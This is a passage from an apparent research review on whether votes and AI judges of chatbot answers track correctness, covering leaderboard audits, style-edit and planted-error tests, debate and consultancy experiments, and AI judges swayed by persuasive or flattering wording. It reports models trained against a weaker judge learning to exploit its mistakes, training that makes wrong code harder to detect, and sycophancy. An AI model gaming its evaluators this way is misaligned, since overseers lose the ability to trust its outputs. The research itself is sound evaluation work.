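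In programming, votes seem to reward code that works and code that follows instructions. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added instructions to programming problems, such as a limit on line length, and used automatic checks to see whether 31 models followed them. A score that combined these checks with unit tests matched Arena's coding ratings better than either did alone. Votes therefore measure some things besides correctness that are useful to programmers.

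In Copilot Arena, programmers choose between suggested pieces of code. Zhong and colleagues note that the resulting rankings have weak or even negative correlations with scores on benchmarks that test whether code works.

### How unreliable votes can produce a good ranking

Averaging can turn poor individual judgments into an accurate ranking. Suppose four models are right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and when only one of two answers is right, raters choose it just 55% of the time. Each model will win 50.5% of votes against the next most accurate model. With about 40,000 votes for each pair, the leaderboard will probably put all four in the correct order.

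*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found a similar pattern when AI models re-judged 4,000 Arena comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with individual votes (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30), but their rankings of nine models were close to the human ranking (correlation of 0.89). Votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of models, and each judge agreed with the votes on 22 of them.

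*ComplexIF* (2026) found the same thing when AI judges checked whether models had followed instructions. The judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but agreed only moderately on individual items (kappas of 0.53 to 0.64).

Averaging works only if the errors don't favor particular models. Another judge in Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna, strongly favored Anthropic's models. Its ranking correlated only 0.17 with the human ranking, and collecting more of its verdicts wouldn't fix that. These studies compare judges with voters or with each other, so they show how averaging works but not which judgments were correct.

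A ranking based on votes can match accuracy even when raters notice only the writing, as long as the more accurate models also write more persuasively. The ranking stops matching accuracy when a developer makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. A correlation between votes and accuracy across models can't show whether the match comes from persuasive writing or from raters' errors cancelling out over many votes, so researchers also need to check individual votes.

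### Audits of individual votes

*BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site where people can run the code from both answers before they vote. Two programmers with more than five years of experience re-judged 470 conversations, running all the code and spending up to ten minutes on each conversation. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2%. The voters therefore did about as well as a second expert would have.

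This is some of the best evidence for votes, but the experts, like the voters, chose the answer they preferred, so their choices aren't verified labels. Running a program shows whether it works on the inputs someone tries, but may not reveal a security flaw.

Agreement was much lower in an Arena analysis that Han and Kim cite. Twelve AI models judged 1,460 text comparisons, and when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The voters may have missed errors or had good reasons that the judges didn't share, or the judges may have shared a bias. In Han and Kim's study, the stronger Claude models agreed with votes less than Haiku did, but without verified labels nobody can tell whether they judge correctness better or worse.

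In the most critical audit, Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Besides the cake-pan vote, Surge cites one about *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a certain line when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said that she speaks it on arriving in Oz. Both examples involve clear factual errors, but Surge chose them to illustrate its argument, so they don't show how common such errors are.

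Surge's 52% figure is weak evidence because it is one company's judgment, and that company sells paid annotation as an alternative. Surge did not publish how it chose the votes, who judged them or what counted as a disagreement.

The treatment of ties alone could change what Surge's 52% figure means. If Surge looked only at votes with a winner, and its judges always picked a side, they would get about the same result by tossing a coin. A result that close to chance would be hard to reconcile with the finding that graduate students mostly agreed with Arena's users, though on fairly easy comparisons.

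If the judges could also choose "tie" or "both bad", they would often disagree with voters by chance. Two people choosing at random among the four buttons, at the rates Arena's users choose them, would disagree 71% of the time, so a disagreement rate of 52% would mean that the votes and Surge's judgments agreed more often than chance. Some of the disagreements would also be cases where either the voter or the judge called a tie and the other slightly preferred one answer, which is little evidence of whether the voter chose something false.

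## Controlled tests of what a rating responds to

An audit can show that a rater chose the wrong answer, but not why. The rater may have missed the error, or may have noticed it and preferred that answer anyway. Real answers differ in many ways at once, so researchers have to control the differences themselves to find out what affects a rating. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Result that counts against the rating as a measure of correctness |
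|---|---|---|---|
| Surface edit | One surface feature, such as length | The claims | One version wins far more than half the votes |
| Planted error | One or more facts | The style | Raters accept the wrong version almost as often as the right one |
| Multitrait-multimethod matrix | The property being rated and the method of rating it | The set of answers | Ratings of correctness follow ratings of something else |
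| Scope test | The number or seriousness of the errors | Everything else | Ratings barely fall as errors add up |

### Changing the style and keeping the claims

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote each answer to exaggerate that feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

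Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most were online workers, who earned $1 per judgment and had to explain their choice in writing. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required some expertise. Four reward models and three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated pairs made in the same way.

People chose the longer version 34% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60% of the time. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 21% and 48%. But the reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often.

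Surprisingly, people chose the sycophantic answer only about 50% of the time, while the AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. With 100 pairs, the margin of error on the human figure is about 10 points either way, so the gap is too large to be chance.

A result of 50% can mean that raters don't care about a feature, or that half of them like it and half dislike it. On the sycophancy pairs, raters disagreed with each other about as much as people choosing at random. A pair scored 1 if all three raters agreed and 2/3 if only two did. The sycophancy pairs averaged 0.74, and random choices would average 0.75.

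Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people gave higher ratings to replies that took their own side in a quarrel, whereas the raters in this study watched a chatbot agree with somebody else. People may like flattery mainly when it is directed at them. GPT-4o was also instructed not to overdo the flattery in its rewrites, so stronger flattery might have produced a different result.

The reward models chose sycophantic answers at a similar rate to people, but their choices differed from the human majority's on about 41% of the pairs. A model can therefore match people's average preference for a feature and still predict poorly which answers they will prefer.

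### Edits that change more than one thing

These results depend on the quality of the edits, and an edit rarely changes just one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o change whether film reviews started with a vowel, which should have no effect on their quality. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the first two words but also corrected the spelling, and a reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing the two versions would conclude that the reward model gives lower scores to reviews that start with a vowel, although the corrected spelling could explain the increase.

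To fix this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the review again, putting the opening vowel back, and then compared the two rewrites. Both had correct spelling and both scored −5.6, so the false effect disappeared. When the researchers applied this method to several leading reward models, they found a much weaker preference for length than they had by simply comparing long and short answers.

Rewriting twice cancels an unwanted change only if the model makes the same change in both directions. GPT-4o corrects typos whichever way it is rewriting, so those corrections cancel. But a model often adds claims when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one, so these changes remain in the comparison.

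Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote their answers twice, but the two versions in their example for length still differ in more than length. In the short version, exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version adds jogging, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, all in one clumsy sentence. Someone who prefers the short version may only be objecting to the writing.

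In the paper's appendix, the instruction for removing structure tells the model to remove agreeable language instead, in the same words as the sycophancy test. This may be a copying error. If the researchers actually used that instruction, both versions may have kept their lists, and the result for structure would be hard to interpret.

The effect of even a tiny edit can be hard to interpret. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges saw the same answer with and without a Markdown bullet in front of it. The result depended on the answer's length. The two formats also appeared in the same order every time, so a preference for the first or second position could look like a preference for bullets.

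Another design adds a distracting feature to the losing answer and counts how often the judge's choice changes. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, did this with four open AI models as judges, making the losing answers more assertive, wordier or more flattering. About 35% of the pairwise choices flipped, compared with 9% when the judges scored each answer separately. Some flips may have been justified, because a newer model, o3-mini, rewrote the answers and could have improved them in other ways. Comparing these results with a control in which o3-mini rewrote the answers without adding the feature would show how many.

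### Breaking a fact and keeping the style

Researchers can also reverse the design by keeping the style the same and planting factual errors, as Wu and Aji did. If raters can judge correctness, they should prefer the version without the error.

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, automated the process of altering facts in correct answers to test fact-checking software. An AI model paraphrases a correct answer, and a program picks out its names, dates, quantities and other factual details. The AI model then ranks these details by importance and changes more of them at each of four levels.

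In the paper's example, the question is who the United States won its independence from. The first altered version moves the adoption of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. In the last version, the colonies are no longer under Spanish rule.

The example also shows two ways that planted errors can mislead. First, the altered date contradicts the rest of the text, which still calls the holiday the Fourth of July and says that Congress had voted "two days earlier, on July 2". A rater could find this mistake without knowing any history, so the test would overestimate how well people catch real errors. Second, the first three altered versions still give the right answer, Britain. A rater who accepts them may have noticed the wrong dates and decided that they didn't matter.

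Errors written by machines may also differ from the errors people make. To check this, the researchers had an expert write altered versions of 20 answers at the same levels. Two evaluators compared these with the automatic versions without knowing which were which, and judged 85% of the pairs to be ties. This suggests that the automatic errors are about as good as an expert's, but errors used to test raters should resemble the mistakes that chatbots make on their own. It is safest to use real mistakes that a fact-checker has found.

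### Leniency and discrimination

Suppose raters judge single answers as right or wrong. Before a chatbot is retrained, they accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Afterward, they accept 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Because they accept more of both, they may have become more willing to accept answers in general. The 20-point rise in the false positive rate therefore doesn't establish that they have become much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

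Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some impression of correctness, and that the rater accepts the answer if this impression is above a threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

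H is the share of right answers that raters accept, and F is the share of wrong answers they accept. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart right and wrong answers seem to the rater. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means the rater is lenient.

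Before retraining, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.40) = −0.25, so d′ is 1.09. The table compares this with the result after retraining.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Approval, if half the answers are right | 60% | 75% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | −0.77 |

Approval rose by 15 points because the raters grew more lenient. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed.

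In a pairwise vote, the rater chooses between two answers and doesn't need a threshold, so leniency may do no harm. In the usual version of signal detection theory, a rater with a d′ of 1.09 picks the right answer over a wrong one 78% of the time, and one with a d′ of 1.03 does so 77% of the time.

But suppose the raters became lenient because the retrained chatbot sounds more confident, which makes all of its answers seem more correct. It would then win about 63% of votes against an equally accurate chatbot that sounds less confident, a lead of about 90 rating points. When its answer is wrong and the other chatbot's is right, raters would choose the right answer 67% of the time instead of 78%. A change that looks like leniency in ratings of single answers can therefore be a serious persuasion confound in votes.

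The same reasoning applies to the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which approval rose by 14.3 points after training and the evaluators' error rate rose by 14.4 points. Accepting one more incorrect program raises both figures, while accepting one more correct program raises approval but lowers the error rate. Since correctness barely changed, nearly all the additional approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. If the evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more of the correct programs too. The training seems to have made correct and incorrect programs harder to tell apart.

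Small changes in d′ are hard to interpret. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the margin of error on a d′ of 1.09 is nearly 0.4. The theory also assumes that making someone more lenient doesn't affect their sensitivity, which isn't quite true. In *Represented but misread* (2026), AI models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20%, usually changed their criterion, as expected, but it also changed d′ by 0.14 on average, twice the difference in the example above.

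### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's matrix can be applied to existing answers, unlike edits and planted errors, which require new ones. It needs several kinds of rater to judge several properties separately. In the invented example below, crowdworkers, experts and an automatic system each rate the same answers for correctness, clarity and persuasiveness. The column numbers refer to the numbered rows.

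| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crowd: correctness | 0.80 | | | | | | | | |
| 2. Crowd: clarity | 0.29 | 0.78 | | | | | | | |
| 3. Crowd: persuasiveness | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.82 | | | | | | |
| 4. Experts: correctness | **0.33** | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.88 | | | | | |
| 5. Experts: clarity | 0.16 | **0.53** | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.80 | | | | |
| 6. Experts: persuasiveness | 0.34 | 0.12 | **0.52** | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.78 | | | |
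| 7. Automatic: correctness | **0.29** | 0.03 | 0.04 | **0.66** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.95 | | |
| 8. Automatic: clarity | 0.16 | **0.50** | 0.14 | 0.07 | **0.58** | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.95 | |
| 9. Automatic: persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.11 | **0.47** | 0.07 | 0.12 | **0.53** | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

The last number in each row is the rating's reliability, its correlation with a repeat of the same measurement. The bold numbers are correlations between two methods of rating the same property. For convergent validity, they should be well above zero. For discriminant validity, each should be higher than the correlations between different properties, whether those properties are rated by the same method or by different ones.

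Experts and the automatic system pass easily on correctness. Their correctness ratings correlate at 0.66 with each other, but at no more than 0.14 with the same method's ratings of clarity or persuasiveness. The crowd also passes on clarity.

The crowd's correctness ratings are reliable (0.80), but they measure something closer to persuasiveness than to correctness. They correlate at 0.33 with the experts' correctness ratings, just as well with the experts' persuasiveness ratings (0.34), and much better with the crowd's own persuasiveness ratings (0.65).

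A correlation between correctness and persuasiveness can be real, since correct answers may be more convincing. In this example, the experts and the automatic system found almost no relationship between the two, so the crowd's correlation of 0.65 is probably a halo effect. If the experts had also found 0.65, the set of answers would be a poor test, because nobody could tell which property the crowd was responding to.

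Real ratings often fail the stricter comparisons. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied them in 360 tests of personality measurements of simulated users. In 99% of the tests, two methods of measuring the same trait agreed better than chance, but only 68% passed every comparison, so checking only for agreement would have missed nearly all the failures.

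Experts can also fail to separate the qualities they are asked to rate. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyzed ratings of news summaries from 17 models, in which three experts scored coherence and relevance separately. Different experts' coherence scores correlated at 0.69 to 0.81. But each expert's scores for coherence and relevance correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71, so the experts may have been rating much the same quality twice. An AI judge did worse, because its coherence score correlated more strongly with the experts' fluency scores (0.75) than with their coherence scores (0.65).

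Planted errors can also test discriminant validity. In Wu and Aji's separate ratings, GPT-4 rated long answers with several major factual errors 995 for language, compared with 1415 for correct answers of the same length, even though the errors were meant to be only factual. The crowd rated the same answers 1023 and 1036 for language. This small gap is weak evidence of discriminant validity, because the crowd's accuracy ratings also hardly responded to errors, so a halo effect could have had little influence on its language ratings.

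### Tests without an answer key

Researchers sometimes know which of two answers should do better without knowing whether either is fully correct. Economists use this kind of knowledge in a scope test, which checks whether people value more of a good thing at least as highly as less of it. In Alexander and Kling's water-quality survey, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o failed such a test in five of eight comparisons, where they gave a lower value to cleaning up a whole region than to cleaning up just the local area inside it.

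The same logic applies to answers. Adding a second error should never make an answer more popular, even if nobody has checked the rest of it. Wu and Aji's results can serve as a scope test:

| Errors in a 100-word answer | Crowd's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major | 1025 | 892 |

Both groups' ratings move in the right direction, falling as the errors get worse, but the crowd's fall by only 66 points, compared with 270 for the experts'. For 50-word answers, the crowd rated the version with one minor error above the correct one, 1002 to 970, though this may be chance.

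Other tests check only for consistency. An evaluator can swap the order of two answers, show the same pair again a week later, or check that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. Failing any of these tests is a bad sign, but passing proves little, because a rater who always picks the answer with more bullet points would pass them all. That rater would do no better than chance on a scope test in which the versions had the same formatting.

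Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions for the second round of tests before running it. This matters because an evaluator who decides afterward what should have changed a rating can explain away almost any result.

### Finding the features that raters reward

All of these tests require someone to suspect a feature in advance, whereas several newer methods search existing votes for features that predict the winner. Fradkin and colleagues measured 13 features of each Arena answer, including reading difficulty, links, emoji and tentative or assertive wording. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) used AI scores for 12 attributes and a model made of many small decision trees, which can capture preferences that a weighted sum misses. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming a weighted sum can badly mislead researchers about which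 criteria matter most.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, learned the features from the data instead of choosing them in advance. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference using only a few of 32 possible features. GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each feature from its five strongest examples, and another model checked the description against 100 new examples.

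Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed this check, compared with four for an older statistical method. One feature separated answers that focus on concrete, measurable steps from answers that accept uncertainty. The study's three AI judges tended to prefer the concrete answers, while people tended to prefer the ones that accept uncertainty.

This result does not necessarily conflict with the evidence that people reward confidence, because the researchers had removed prompts with an objectively correct answer. They expected correctness to be the main reason for people's choices on those prompts, and thought their method was unlikely to detect it. A validity study has to test whether correctness is the main reason, so the method would be more useful here if applied to the excluded prompts.

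The features that these methods find are only correlated with votes, as *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) says of its own results. Such correlations can mislead. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers in reward-model training data contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54% of the time. When the researchers added jargon to an answer themselves, people chose it only 21% of the time. The questions and raters were different, but a likely explanation is that answers with jargon often have other strengths. Searching votes is a good way to find features worth testing, and editing answers to change a feature can then show whether people like it.

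### A minimal validity study

An evaluator who runs a leaderboard could combine the two main designs, surface edits and planted errors, in one small study:

1. Write down the claim to test and the result that would refute it. For example, "When a plain right answer competes with a persuasive wrong one, raters choose the right one more than half the time."
2. Draw prompts at random from those that real users have typed, and keep the ones whose answers someone can verify.
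3. Find a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, using real mistakes by current models where possible.
4. Have an AI model rewrite each answer twice, once in a plain style and once in a persuasive style. Ask a fact-checker to confirm that both versions make the same claims.
5. Show raters three kinds of pairs: right against wrong in the same style, persuasive against plain when both are right, and plain and right against persuasive and wrong. Put the answers in random order, and give raters the same time, pay and instructions as usual.
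6. Report the result for each kind of pair with its margin of error, including any that contradict the claim.

The first kind of pair shows how much raters respond to correctness, the second shows how much they respond to style, and the third shows which matters more when the two conflict. The invented raters in the two-term model of a vote would choose the right answer in 62% of the first kind, the persuasive answer in 69% of the second, and the right answer in 43% of the third.

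The number of votes depends on the smallest effect that the evaluator wants to detect. If the true share of votes is p, the number needed to distinguish it from 50% is:

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| True share of votes | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
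| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

A target of 55% is reasonable because it corresponds to a lead of about 35 rating points. The formula assumes that votes are independent, but votes on the same pair tend to agree. With three votes per pair and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the study needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many votes, or about 1,250 votes on 418 pairs. The three kinds of pairs together need about 3,760 votes, which would cost about $3,800 at the $1 per judgment that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid.

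Finding and checking the answers to 418 prompts would probably cost more than that. An evaluator can check fewer prompts by collecting more votes per pair. With six votes per pair, 327 prompts would be enough, but the total number of votes would rise to about 5,900.

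## Helping or replacing the human rater

If raters miss errors because checking is slow and difficult, an evaluator can give them more time, better sources, or an AI model's critique of the answers. The evaluator can also replace the raters with software. Researchers have tested versions of all these remedies, and most help somewhat.

### Better conditions

Access to the evidence seems to make the largest difference. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used difficult two-choice questions about science-fiction stories. People who hadn't seen the story chose the right answer 60% of the time. In an earlier study of the same kind of questions, people who had the story got 89% right.

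A source doesn't help much without time to read it. The evaluators in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues had the passage too, but they had only three minutes per answer and were often wrong even before the model's training. A typical story in the study by Khan and colleagues had about 7,000 tokens, which takes most people about 20 minutes to read. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

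Another option is to pay raters for accuracy. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, paid people $4.50 to judge an argument about a detective story, plus 50 cents if they identified the real culprit, and required them to spend a minimum time on each speech. Rhetoric that added no evidence still swayed the judges. Bonuses also didn't fully protect the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Neither study had a comparison group without the bonus, so we can't tell how much it helped, if at all. The follow-ups to the Dr. Fox study did vary the incentive, and students with a reason to learn focused more on content.

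Bonuses for accuracy also require verified labels for at least some prompts. A company could mix those prompts in with the others and base the bonus on them alone, without telling raters which ones they are.

Expert raters are another option, and Wu and Aji's well-educated judges caught more major errors than the crowd. But expert raters are easy to confuse with expert prompts. In December 2025 Arena published an analysis of Arena Expert, which compares how models do on "general" and "expert" prompts. Expert prompts are hard to answer, but the people who type them aren't necessarily experts. A patient may paste in a pathology report because she can't interpret it, and her vote is weak evidence of which interpretation is right.

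Asking about correctness separately from style takes almost no extra effort, but in Wu and Aji's experiment it helped GPT-4 and not the crowd raters. Telling raters what to look for might work better. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants who cited physical evidence to explain their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This is only a correlation, and physical evidence may have been more prominent in the easier stories. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges could work through a checklist before deciding, but they didn't test one.

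### Two debaters or one adviser

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

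In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debaters and advisers could read the story but the judges couldn't. Both formats had three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words per round and each adviser up to 300, so judges had about the same amount to read. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

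| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who read a debate about a story they had never seen did about as well as people who had read the story. They were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. They also had a good sense of when they were right. Keeping only the judgments made with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%.

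These judges were better than most raters. Khan and colleagues recruited and trained 30 people, then kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. The selection didn't use the answer key, so a company could copy it for questions that have no verified labels.

### Why a persuasive opponent can help

Khan and colleagues then made the debaters and advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate as the debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as the advisers did.

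The result for advisers follows from arithmetic. Suppose an adviser gives right and wrong answers equally often, and a judge accepts 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 65% of the time (the average of 70% and 60%). A more persuasive adviser might raise the acceptance rates to 90% and 75%, which lowers the judge's accuracy to 57.5%. If the judge accepts every answer, accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance.

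In a debate, both sides become more persuasive at once. In the two-term model of a vote, this keeps Δs near zero, so the decision depends more on Δc, the difference in correctness. An opponent also brings up evidence that the judge wouldn't know to ask for. In consultancy, human judges most often made mistakes because they failed to get the key quotations out of an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote them.

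Khan and colleagues found that persuasive skill helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than when they argued for the wrong one. They found this using stories with verified quotations, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere. Without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different plot, and a judge who can't see the original story couldn't tell.

A pair of answers on Arena differs from a debate because neither model is shown the other's answer or points out its mistakes, and one may be much more persuasive than the other.

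### Debates about facts and detective stories

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical of those views. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

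A single adviser could do a lot of good or a lot of harm. An adviser arguing for the right answer changed the minds of 75% of judges who were initially wrong, while one arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of 51% of judges who were initially right. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points with an adviser and 10 points in a debate.

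These results exaggerate the danger of asking a chatbot for advice, because the adviser was designed to be wrong about half the time. Someone who always follows an assistant that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticized consultancy as a benchmark. Debate is also slow. In the COVID-19 study, each session covered one claim and lasted about 11 minutes, while many ordinary votes take a minute or so.

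A larger experiment found a less certain benefit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several experiments on unfamiliar technologies, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser.

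The 16-point increase is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, which gives that score a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Because the judges started below 50%, some of their improvement could have come from becoming unsure and guessing.

Combining several people's judgments gave better results. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

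The judges in this experiment had no verified quotations, which may be why debate helped less than it had in 2024. Carro and colleagues describe the same pattern in their review of earlier work. Debate has helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but without that advantage it hasn't consistently beaten asking judges directly.

### When one debater uses rhetorical tricks

Liu and colleagues tested whether an opponent protects judges from rhetoric. They had AI models debate which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories. They then rewrote only one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or "anchoring", which repeats early information to fix it in the judge's mind. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without reading the original story.

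The rewriting shifted choices toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Starting from an even split, that equals a lead of about 60 rating points. All four techniques had effects in the same direction, but no individual effect was statistically significant.

The researchers kept only rewrites that changed the decision of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. They also gave the tricks to only one side. If training taught both debaters to use them, the effects might largely cancel, though the extra jargon would help no one. Every participant read a debate, so the study can't show whether having an opponent reduced the rhetoric's effect.

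Participants who noticed the rhetoric were better at resisting it. Those who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, only 30% of participants identified it.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The comparison is therefore between one pair of stories and another, and the second pair may have been harder to solve.

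### Critiques and checking aids

A critic can help without arguing for an answer of its own. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied critics during training, with an AI judge instead of a human. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style maths problems, with a reward that depended on whether a weaker model judged its answers correct. They had an answer key but used it only to track accuracy.

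Without a critic, the judge's approval rose while accuracy fell, as the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other version, the same model also acted as a critic and was rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. The critic raised the peak only slightly, but accuracy with the critic didn't fall afterward. That may matter more for tasks without an answer key, where a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

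The critic had its own persuasion problem. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to these critiques.

People can also trust an aid too much. Many companies have an AI model score an answer first and then ask a person to correct the score. The University of New Hampshire paper *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw the machine's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong.

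Copying a fact-checking tool can make individual raters more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. Suppose raters working alone choose the right answer 65% of the time, and the tool is right 80% of the time. Raters who copy the tool will be right 80% of the time, and so will their majority vote, because they all give the same answer. But if 15 raters work alone and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right 89% of the time. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so the advantage of independence would be smaller.

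Evaluators can keep raters' opinions partly independent of the aid by recording them before showing it. The University of New Hampshire article warns that grading long answers without help is tedious and inconsistent, and that people often change their criteria as they go. It recommends instead that experts decide what information a good answer needs and that software check answers for it.

### Asking again later

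Some errors become obvious only when people act on an answer. The rater in the cake-pan example would probably have voted differently after the batter overflowed or the cake came out too thin. Feedback given after the rater has seen the consequences is called hindsight feedback.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, so *RLHS* (2025) simulates them. Before evaluators rate advice, they see a prediction of what will happen to someone who follows it. The study compared this method with ordinary RLHF, which uses immediate ratings, on three tasks where an AI model advises a user. In simulations and in experiments with people, models trained on these hindsight ratings gave advice that served users better, and users remained highly satisfied.

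This method depends on the simulation being accurate. If the simulator also treats the two cake pans as the same size, it will predict that the cake turns out fine. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple prediction may not be enough when consequences unfold over many steps.

Real consequences don't always show whether an answer was correct either. Most people who learn the wrong date for a battle face no consequences, and a cake can fail because of the oven even if the recipe was good. Someone whose chatbot wrongly took their side in a quarrel might lose a friend and blame the friend. Hindsight ratings therefore suit practical advice with quick, visible results, such as a recipe or a software fix, better than most other questions.

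### AI judges and persuasive wording

AI judges are cheap and don't get bored, but they are also susceptible to persuasion. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models grade incorrect maths solutions from 0 to 5. They then added sentences irrelevant to the mathematics. Some flattered the grader, some claimed an expert had approved the solution, and some said it followed patterns the grader had approved before.

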